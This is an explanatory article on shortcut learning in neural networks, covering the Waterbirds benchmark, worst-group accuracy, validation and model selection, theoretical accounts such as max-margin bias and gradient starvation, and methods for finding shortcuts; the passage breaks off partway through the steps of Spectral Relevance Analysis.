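# Shortcut learning in neural networks: how validation data, early stopping and model selection reveal or hide it

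## What shortcuts are and how models are validated and selected

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to rely on features that predict the right answer in its training data but stop predicting it when conditions change. A neural network is a program with many weights, which training adjusts until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. These adjustments depend only on how well the outputs match the labels, so if two properties of an example both predict the label, the network may come to depend on either. Its developers may not notice which one until they use the network in new conditions.

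Photographs of birds give the standard example. Suppose somebody wants to sort them into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) and landbirds. Most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have trees. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto oceans, lakes and forests, so that in the training data 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The background alone is then a very good guide. By the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), 98.4% of the training pictures with a land background show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. (The table there prints the two bird labels the wrong way round, which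 is worth knowing before copying from it.)

The background here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. The bird's appearance is the core feature, which defines the label and keeps predicting it. A group is all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, so Waterbirds has four: landbirds on land (3,498 training pictures), landbirds on water (184), waterbirds on water (1,057) and waterbirds on land (56). Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are minority groups, meaning they are rare in training and the shortcut predicts the wrong label for them.

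### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all examples in a set that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Both have a counterpart in terms of loss, the number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ for the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$, $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group $g$, and $p_g$ for that group's share of the data. The average risk is

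$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\sum_{g} p_g\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

and the worst-group risk is

$$R_{\text{wg}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pair of risks. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each risk is one minus the matching accuracy. The important difference is that the average risk weights each group by $p_g$, its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so a model that gets every one of them wrong adds only 0.012 to its average risk.

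Here is how that plays out on 1,000 new photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data. The accuracies are invented.

| Group | Photographs | Background suggests | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | landbird | 723 | 99.0% |
| Landbird on water | 38 | waterbird | 19 | 50.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 12 | landbird | 3 | 25.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | waterbird | 209 | 95.0% |
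| All | 1,000 | | 954 | 95.4% |

Average accuracy is 95.4% and worst-group accuracy is 25%. A rule that ignored the bird and answered from the background would get 950 of the 1,000 right. If the model got all 12 waterbirds on land right, average accuracy would rise by only 0.9 points.

Two other measures can be calculated from the same table. Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the label class where the model does worst, and it requires no record of the backgrounds. It is 91.4% here (212 of 232 waterbirds), which looks fine because the waterbirds on water far outnumber those on land. Accuracy on a group-balanced set, in which every group has the same number of examples, would be about 67%.

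Real networks show the same pattern, though less starkly. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and got 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. A rule that used only the background would score zero on that group, so the network had also learned something about birds, which shows that a network can rely on a shortcut partially.

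Sagawa and colleagues give a reason, independent of fairness, to focus on worst-group accuracy rather than an average that gives small groups more weight. Suppose the groups appear in unknown proportions $q_g$ where the model is deployed. Its accuracy there is $\sum_g q_g A_g$, where $A_g$ is its accuracy on group $g$. Because a weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value it averages, worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for every mix of the groups. The bound holds only for mixes of the groups that have been defined, and only if the images within each group stay the same kind of image.

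### What training, validation and test data are for

Developers split their labelled data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model's weights. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Developers then rank candidate models by a selection score computed on the validation data, which are not used in training, and pick one. Finally, they measure the chosen model on the test data. If they instead use test scores to pick a model, the test set becomes a second validation set, and the chosen model's score on it will tend to be too high.

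Training data cannot be used to rank models, because large networks fit it almost perfectly. The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on its worst test group had scored 100% on every training group, including the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Developers usually use validation data to make four decisions. One is which settings to use, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) or the strength of a penalty on large weights. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, drew 16 random combinations of settings for each method and used the validation set to choose among them. Another decision is which checkpoint to use, where a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. One of the Waterbirds runs by Sagawa and colleagues made 300 passes over the data,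 which gives 300 possible stopping places if the developer saves one copy per pass. Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to an earlier copy, based on a validation score.

Teams also use validation data to choose between runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes whatever is random in a run, such as the order of the examples. When Yang and colleagues repeated standard training on Waterbirds with three seeds and the same settings, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Averaging over seeds is right for comparing methods, but a team that has to ship one model must pick one run. Finally, teams use validation data to choose between methods, such as standard training and a method meant to protect minority groups.

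These choices multiply, so 16 settings with 50 checkpoints each give 800 candidates for a single method and seed. If the selection score doesn't reflect a flaw in a model, even a search this large will avoid that flaw only by luck.

Validation data usually contains the same shortcut as the training data, because developers shuffle their examples and set some aside at random. This produces an in-distribution validation set, which has the same mix of groups as the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels,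 since the moons are smaller. All three also work on any held-out set drawn in the same way, so a score on such a set can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

The Waterbirds benchmark has an unusual validation set. Sagawa and colleagues kept 20% of the original training photographs for validation, but in the validation and test sets they put half of each kind of bird on land and half on water. With the training set's skewed mix, a validation set of 1,199 pictures would have held about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single picture would have moved that group's accuracy by about seven percentage points. They could balance the backgrounds only because they were making the pictures themselves, and they warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy would be harder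 and noisier with a skewed validation set. So a method that does well on Waterbirds has had better validation data than most developers can expect. Because the test set is rebalanced too, they calculate the "average accuracy" they report for Waterbirds by weighting each test group's accuracy by that group's share of the training data.

### The datasets that recur

A handful of datasets carry most of the research. The sizes below come from Sagawa and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues.

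| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | blond hair or not, in photographs of celebrities | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never*, *nothing*) | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed sentences with a negation word (0.7%) |
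| CivilComments | toxic or non-toxic online comment | mention of a demographic identity | 148,304 | 1,003 comments (0.7%) |
| CXRMultisite | pneumonia or not, in chest X-rays | hospital where the X-ray was taken | 338,134 | 574 X-rays (0.2%) |

CXRMultisite merges two hospital collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford. Pneumonia is so rare in the merged data that a model that never diagnosed it would have an average accuracy of roughly 98.5%. Yang and colleagues also use each collection separately, where the model must identify X-rays with no finding and the groups are based on race and gender. The smallest training group has 7,846 images in MIMIC-CXR and 506 in CheXpert.

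The smallest group in CivilComments depends on how the groups are defined. The version in *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that made the dataset a standard test, has 450,000 comments and takes the worst accuracy over 16 groups, which are the toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities. Other papers group comments by toxicity and whether they mention any identity, which gives four groups, the smallest with roughly 12,700 training comments. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions aren't comparable.

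The shortcuts also differ greatly in strength, which a single average over several benchmarks can hide. Yang and colleagues measure how much the shortcut reveals about the label on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Waterbirds scores 0.67, CXRMultisite 0.13, CelebA 0.11, MultiNLI 0.04 and CivilComments 0.02. In CelebA the shortcut works in only one direction, because 98% of the men are not blond but neither are three quarters of the women. MultiNLI's low score partly reflects how rarely negation words occur. When one does occur, the share of entailed sentences falls from 35% to 10%, so a network can gain a lot by using it on those examples. CivilComments is a doubtful example of a shortcut, because about 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest, and Yang and colleagues class the dataset under class and attribute imbalance, not spurious correlation.

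Waterbirds is also the only one of the four image and text benchmarks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) (the first four in the table) that has a shift between the training distribution and the data used for evaluation. It is small, artificial and extreme, and many claims about shortcuts rest on it.

### Where the term comes from

The article by Geirhos and colleagues popularized the term "shortcut learning", but they did not claim that the phenomenon was new. Animal psychologists had long discussed unintended cue learning, and the article describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the decision rule and "shortcut feature" for what the rule depends on, but "shortcut" is now used for both.

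Several other names are in use. "Clever Hans behaviour" is named after a horse that appeared to understand questions but was responding to the faces of the people asking them. "Spurious correlation", the usual term in work on group accuracy, refers to the association in the data, which exists whether or not a network exploits it. Ye and colleagues define it through an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. Their objection is reasonable, and it matters for validation because if every waterbird in the data were on water and every landbird on land, there would be no minority groups, and no held-out part of those data could expose the shortcut.

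The term "confounder" causes the most confusion. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them vary together. The bird is the confounder in Waterbirds in this sense, because its characteristics determine both where it lives and what kind of bird it is. Many machine-learning papers instead call the background the confounder. Steinmann and colleagues recommend using the word only in its causal sense.

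They also insist that a feature is a shortcut only relative to a task. If the aim were to classify pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut. The distinction is less clear in medical cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and which did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Knowing the hospital helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The token would have kept predicting the label at the original hospitals as long as their patients stayed much the same. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on where the developers mean to use the classifier and on whether they want a diagnosis or just a good guess, neither of which can be determined from the X-rays.

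## Why training settles on a shortcut

A network may learn a shortcut simply because the shortcut is the better guide. Suppose each example has two features, and each feature points to one of two equally common labels. The core feature points to the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 95% of the time. They err independently, so for a given label a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. If the label $y$ and both features take the values $+1$ and $-1$, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the label as

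$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=x_{\text{core}}\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+x_{\text{short}}\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=2.20\,x_{\text{core}}+2.94\,x_{\text{short}}.$$

Logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features, learns these weights (ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and ln 19 ≈ 2.94) if it has enough data. The shortcut has the larger weight, so the model follows it whenever the two features disagree.

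| Core feature | Shortcut | Share of examples | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | right |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | right |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | wrong |

The model is 95% accurate, and a model that used only the core feature would be 90% accurate. The core feature affects the model's confidence, which is 99.4% when the two features agree and 68% when they conflict, but it never changes an answer. If the shortcut starts pointing to the wrong label 95% of the time, this model's accuracy drops to 5%, while the core-only model's stays at 90%.

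Training has worked correctly here, since no other rule predicts these data better. Training on more data of the same kind would give the same weights, and this model would score five points higher than the core-only model on an in-distribution validation set.

Colour is the shortcut in Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that classifies the shapes perfectly can score only 75%. The digit's colour matches the label in 90% of one set of training images and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network with standard training scored 23.7% on the test images, while one given the digits in grey scored 73.0%.

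### When the core feature is perfect

That explanation doesn't cover Waterbirds, where the bird always determines the label. A network that used only the bird could classify every image correctly. It would even score higher on an in-distribution validation set than a network that relied on the background, though only slightly, because the minority groups are so small.

The loss helps explain why training still uses the background. For an example with label $y=\pm1$ and model output $f(x)$, the margin is $m=y f(x)$, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence in the right answer. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, keeps enlarging them even after the model gets every answer right.

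When a linear model is trained on data it can classify perfectly, its weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this result to explain shortcut learning in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. If a shortcut lets the model reach a margin of 1 with smaller weights, the trained model will use it.

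A correlation between the shortcut and the label isn't enough on its own to make training settle on the shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start with a dataset of only four kinds of point, where the core feature equals the label and the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $p$ of cases. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every point a margin of 1. Adding weight to the shortcut would raise the margin of points where it agrees with the label and lower the margin of points where it disagrees, so the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut for any $p$ below 1. They then identify two things that break this result, which they call the geometric skew and the statistical skew.

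The geometric skew comes from hard examples. Say the core evidence has strength 1 for a waterbird in plain view and 0.2 for one half hidden by reeds. The training set includes a half-hidden waterbird on water, but the few waterbirds on land are all in plain view. (The numbers are invented, and landbirds mirror them.) A classifier that used only the core feature would need a weight of 5 to give the half-hidden bird a margin of 1. With the shortcut coded as $\pm1$, weights of 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the background also work:

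- half-hidden waterbird on water: $0.2\times1.67+0.67=1$
- plain waterbird on land: $1.67-0.67=1$

This weight vector has length 1.80 instead of 5 and is the max-margin solution. It classifies every training example correctly, as well as plain waterbirds on land at test time. But a half-hidden waterbird on land has a margin of $0.33-0.67=-0.33$, so the model classifies it as a landbird.

Hard examples tend to be in the majority because the majority has more examples of every sort. Nagarajan and colleagues checked on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, that the weights needed to fit a dataset grow with its size. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder cases, but they don't prove it. Write $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ for the length of the shortest core-only weights that give the minority examples a margin of 1, and $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ for the same quantity over all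 the examples. Their theorem, in its informal version, bounds the shortcut's weight:

$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}}\;\le\; w_{\text{short}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}-1.$$

In the example the ratio is 1/5, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4, a wide range around 0.67. The bounds are more informative at the extremes. As the minority group shrinks towards zero, the lower bound approaches 1. With a weight of 1, a reversed shortcut reduces the margin by 2, which is enough to flip the prediction for an example whose margin was 1.

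The same reasoning predicts a failure that a table of labels against backgrounds would not reveal. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, about 20 of them greenish and the rest bluish, with no relation between tint and species. When they tinted all the test pictures green, the accuracy of a ResNet image network fell by more than 20 points. They attribute the drop to a difference between the two colour channels, which correlates with the species as long as most pictures are blue. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were green.

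The statistical skew appears even in the four-point dataset, because nobody trains forever. With very small steps and the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves much like cross-entropy, the weights after training time $t$ are given by

$$w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{short}}=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{short}}=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big).$$

For a shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time, this works out as follows.

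| Training time $t$ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

At the start every example has the same loss, so 95 examples push the shortcut weight up for every 5 that push it down. The weight levels off at 1.47 (half of ln 19), where the minority examples' larger losses make up for their smaller number, and it never falls back. The core weight overtakes it but grows only logarithmically. All four kinds of point are classified correctly throughout, so the shortcut causes errors only on examples with weaker core evidence. A minority example with a quarter of the usual core strength is misclassified at $t=100$, when the core feature contributes 0.96 against the shortcut's 1.43, and is barely classified correctly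 at $t=1{,}000$, when the contributions are 1.52 and 1.47.

### Memorising the minority

A network can be perfect on its minority training examples and poor on new ones, which neither skew explains. Puli and colleagues show how this can happen in a small experiment. Each example had 300 numbers. One was the core feature, which equaled the label. Another was the shortcut, which agreed with the label 90% of the time and was multiplied by 10. The other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

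The model got every training example right, with a final loss of around $10^{-9}$, yet its test accuracy was below 40%. Even after 50,000 passes over the data, it did no better than chance. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut pointed to the right label and about 30% where it didn't. The model had still reduced its loss on the minority training examples to nearly zero by using the noise.

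A rough calculation shows why a model can use the shortcut and memorize the minority with smaller weights than the core feature needs. In a training set of 1,000 examples, 10 are in the minority, each example has 1,000 noise numbers, and the shortcut is again multiplied by 10. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of $-1$, so each minority example needs another 2 to reach a margin of 1. To supply it, the model can multiply each minority example's noise vector by its label, add up the results, and use a small multiple of the sum as its noise weights. A noise vector's overlap with itself is about 1,000, while its overlap with another is due to chance and is typically about 32, in either direction. A multiple of 0.002 therefore adds about 2 to each minority margin and much less to the rest.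 The total length of the weights, including the shortcut's, is about 0.22. Allowing for unlucky overlaps raises it to perhaps 0.5, which is still half of what the core feature needs.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version. If the minority is less than a tenth of the training data, the noise has enough dimensions relative to the size of the minority, and the shortcut has large enough values, then with high probability the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance. The result holds even for models with fewer weights than training examples, like the one in the experiment, although several earlier papers had named overparameterisation (having more weights than training examples) as a cause of shortcut learning.

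The assumption most open to question is that the shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, which lets the network use it with a much smaller weight. Puli and colleagues chose this factor to mirror the observation that networks usually learn shortcuts first. Because the theorem assumes the difference in size, it can't show whether a background really is "larger" than a bird inside an image network.

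The pattern matches the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, which classified every training group perfectly but made mistakes on new pictures. A network with millions of weights can easily memorize the labels of the 56 waterbirds on land from accidental details of their pictures, such as a particular branch or the angle of a wing, which don't help it classify new pictures.

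### Features that are easy to learn

So far the shortcut and the core feature have both been single numbers that a linear model can use directly. In photographs they also differ in complexity, since water can be recognised from little more than colour and texture, while recognising a gull requires shape. Networks tend to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. Puli and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and colleagues (2020) that a network given a linear and a non-linear feature learns the linear one in its first pass over the data. They also cite experiments by Hermann and Lampinen (2020) in which networks relied more on an easily decoded feature than on a more predictive one. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the beginning of training. If the core feature predicts better, simplicity bias by itself doesn't explain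 why the network doesn't learn it later.

One reason training settles on a shortcut is gradient starvation, in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). This happens because cross-entropy loss scales each example's gradient by $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the example's margin. The factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.0025 at a margin of 6. Once the network can classify an example confidently from one feature, it learns almost nothing from that example about any other feature.

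Suppose the network has learned only the 95% shortcut, so majority examples have a margin of 2.94 and minority examples have a margin of $-2.94$. Each majority example then pulls with strength 0.05 and each minority example with strength 0.95. The average pull towards the core feature has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095, and half of the remaining pull comes from the minority, which makes up 5% of the data. If the network then memorises the minority examples, that half disappears too. Starvation and memorisation therefore make each other worse, although the theories treat them separately.

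Pezeshki and colleagues defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when learning one affects learning the other. The proof covers two-label tasks and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights, and it assumes a penalty on large weights. They also demonstrated starvation in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained on two curved clouds of points. When the clouds overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. It used only the horizontal coordinate when the researchers moved the clouds just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. Longer training and the common regularisation methods they tried did not change this.

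Their theory also suggests a fix, which they call spectral decoupling. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, so confidence in one feature stops paying off. On Colored MNIST it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned the colours: on blank images with only a colour, it followed the colour as faithfully as the standard network did. But it was less confident about colour, so the shape could outvote it. (They used the test conditions to tune every method in this comparison, as they say themselves, so the 68.4% shows what the penalty can do and not what a developer would get.)

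On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy by three points. This variant had four settings to tune, and the baseline was weak. Puli and colleagues got 72.8% from standard training on the same dataset when they used validation worst-group accuracy to choose the settings and the checkpoint, and 81.4% from spectral decoupling. The gain over this better-tuned baseline was 8.6 points instead of 43.

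### A proof for a network that learns its own features

Most of the theory above is about linear models or networks that behave almost like them. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) instead analyse a small two-layer network. Both layers are trained in the ordinary way with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are the same or different, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so a linear model can't learn the rule. The third number is the shortcut and agrees with the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

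They compare the result with what happens when there is no shortcut. An earlier proof by Glasgow (2024) showed that a network like this learns XOR in a number of steps proportional to $\ln d$ divided by the learning rate. With the shortcut present, after the same number of steps, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as $d$ grows. Training passes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output.
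2. The shortcut then grows exponentially. The XOR feature also multiplies from step to step, but it has a much smaller start. A single number that correlates with the label gets a steady push from the first step, and the corresponding push for XOR is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, or 100 when $d$ is 10,000.
3. For most of the run, the margins on the majority are already large, so the pull towards XOR becomes exponentially weak. This is gradient starvation, now in a network that isn't linear.

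The proof assumes that the minority share $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\ln d$ as the input length $d$ grows, so the share goes to zero. It also assumes a wide enough network, small initial weights, large batches and fresh examples at every step.

For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified analysis of a single hidden unit. There the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which for a 5% minority is the familiar 2.94. The XOR feature then grows exponentially at the rate

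$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This value is 0.28 for a minority of 5%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. The core feature therefore takes roughly three times as long to overtake the shortcut at 1% as at 5%, and roughly twenty times as long at 0.1% as at 5%. In the simulations with a large enough minority, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups perfectly. It also kept the shortcut, with some hidden units devoted to one feature and some to the other.

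### Experiments that separate the explanations

These accounts differ in whether they attribute shortcuts to the mix of examples, the loss function, or the network and the way it learns. More than one can be correct, but some experiments change one factor and hold the others fixed.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect of imbalance by duplicating training images. They first gave each image two versions, one with a shortcut that matched its label and one with a shortcut that didn't, so the shortcut was useless for predicting the label. Then they duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new hard cases and left the max-margin classifier unchanged. Yet networks trained on the duplicated data depended more on the shortcut, both on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Imbalance therefore increases dependence on a shortcut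 in training runs of ordinary length, even when the geometry of the data stays the same.

The linear experiment by Puli and colleagues rules out causes other than the preference for large margins. The core feature predicts the label perfectly, so the shortcut adds no information. Both features are linear, so the core is no more complex than the shortcut, and the model has fewer weights than examples. The factor of 10 strengthens the effect of the margin preference and also makes the shortcut faster to learn. On this evidence, shortcut learning doesn't require a difference in complexity, but it may require a difference in ease of learning.

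They also changed the loss while keeping the data the same. They reasoned that a shortcut makes margins unequal between groups, so if small margins everywhere are enough, a loss that discourages very large margins should remove the incentive to use the shortcut. They tried four such losses, one of them identical to the spectral decoupling penalty. Test accuracy became nearly perfect on the linear task, but results on real data were more modest. The ranges below cover the four losses.

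| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, chosen with group labels | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin-limiting losses, chosen with group labels | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Standard training, chosen without group labels | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Margin-limiting losses, chosen without group labels | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

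Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the CelebA result for standard training in the first row has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the gain on CelebA is uncertain. The loss clearly matters, but even the best of these models gets about a fifth of the worst Waterbirds group wrong. Other training settings matter too. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights moved the worst-group accuracy of standard training by more than 20 points.

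Spectral decoupling has two rival explanations, gradient starvation and a preference for equal margins. The penalty works on the linear task, but Puli and colleagues point out that this task violates an assumption in Pezeshki and colleagues' proof of gradient starvation. The theorem therefore can't explain the penalty's success there, whereas a preference for equal margins can. This is a gap in the theorem, but starvation may still be happening, because the loss itself makes examples pull less on the weights as the model grows confident about them. Puli and colleagues also fairly object that the geometric account shows only that the shortcut gets some weight. They give an example where it does and test accuracy is still 100%.

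In the XOR proof, the network sees each batch once, so it has no fixed set of minority examples to memorise, yet it still ends up with almost no accuracy on the minority. The failure therefore doesn't require memorisation, though memorisation can hide it from anyone looking at training accuracy.

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that even the simplest tasks have no single mechanism, and later work supports this. None of these experiments shows how much each cause contributes to the errors of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The explanations also imply different remedies. If statistical skew is the main problem, giving minority examples more weight in the loss should help, because training doesn't push the model toward or away from the shortcut when the minority and majority groups have equal total weight. Under the max-margin explanation, reweighting doesn't change the solution a linear model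 reaches after long training, but removing majority examples can, because some of the examples removed are hard ones.

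## Finding the shortcuts a trained network uses

Giving minority examples more weight, or removing some majority examples, requires knowing what the shortcut is. The shortcut in Waterbirds is known because the dataset's makers put it there. A team that has just trained a network on its own data usually has a good average score and doesn't suspect any particular shortcut.

### What the errors have in common

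The easiest place to look for shortcuts is in the model's mistakes on held-out data. In the invented example of 1,000 bird photographs, the model gets 46 wrong, 26 of landbirds and 20 of waterbirds. Suppose someone records the background of each misclassified photograph.

| | Unusual background, all photographs | Unusual background, errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds (on water) | 38 of 768 (5%) | 19 of 26 (73%) |
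| Waterbirds (on land) | 12 of 232 (5%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The errors must be compared with all the photographs. Most of the misclassified waterbirds (11 of 20) are on water, so a person who looked only at the errors could easily conclude that the background had nothing to do with them. The comparison reveals the shortcut because the share of waterbirds on land rises from 5% in all the photographs to 45% in the errors.

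A person can't easily find what thousands of misclassified images have in common by eye. In a common approach, a clustering algorithm groups the images by their values in the network's last hidden layer, and a person then names what each group shares. Researchers use the term "slice discovery" for the search for groups of images that a network often misclassifies. Some versions use metadata, such as the type of scanner, instead of the network's internal values.

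Error inspection needs labelled held-out data in which the shortcut fails often enough for somebody to notice. If a validation set has 14 waterbirds on land and the model gets 60% of them right, there are only about six errors, which are easy to overlook.

Finding a cluster of errors also doesn't identify their cause. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that poor performance on a slice may come from one shortcut, from several, or from images that lack evidence for the right answer. The waterbirds on land, for example, might be smaller or blurrier than the rest. Any shortcut that a cluster suggests therefore still needs to be tested.

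### Maps of what the model relied on

Attribution maps don't depend on errors. They give every pixel a number for how much it contributed to the model's output, which software can display as a heatmap. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output score and works backwards. It divides the relevance $R_j$ of each unit $j$ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

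$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs get relevance 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the output score.

The best-known shortcut found this way is a tag on photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network and an older, non-neural classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did well on horses. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source that nobody had noticed before.

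Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, and it can mislead, because a model that relies on a tag will produce perfectly sensible maps for the pictures without one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore cluster the maps, a procedure they call Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the steps:

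1. Compute a map $h_i$ for every image of interest, usually all those of one class, and shrink the maps.
2. Link each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with a similarity of $s_{ij}=\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. All other similarities are zero.
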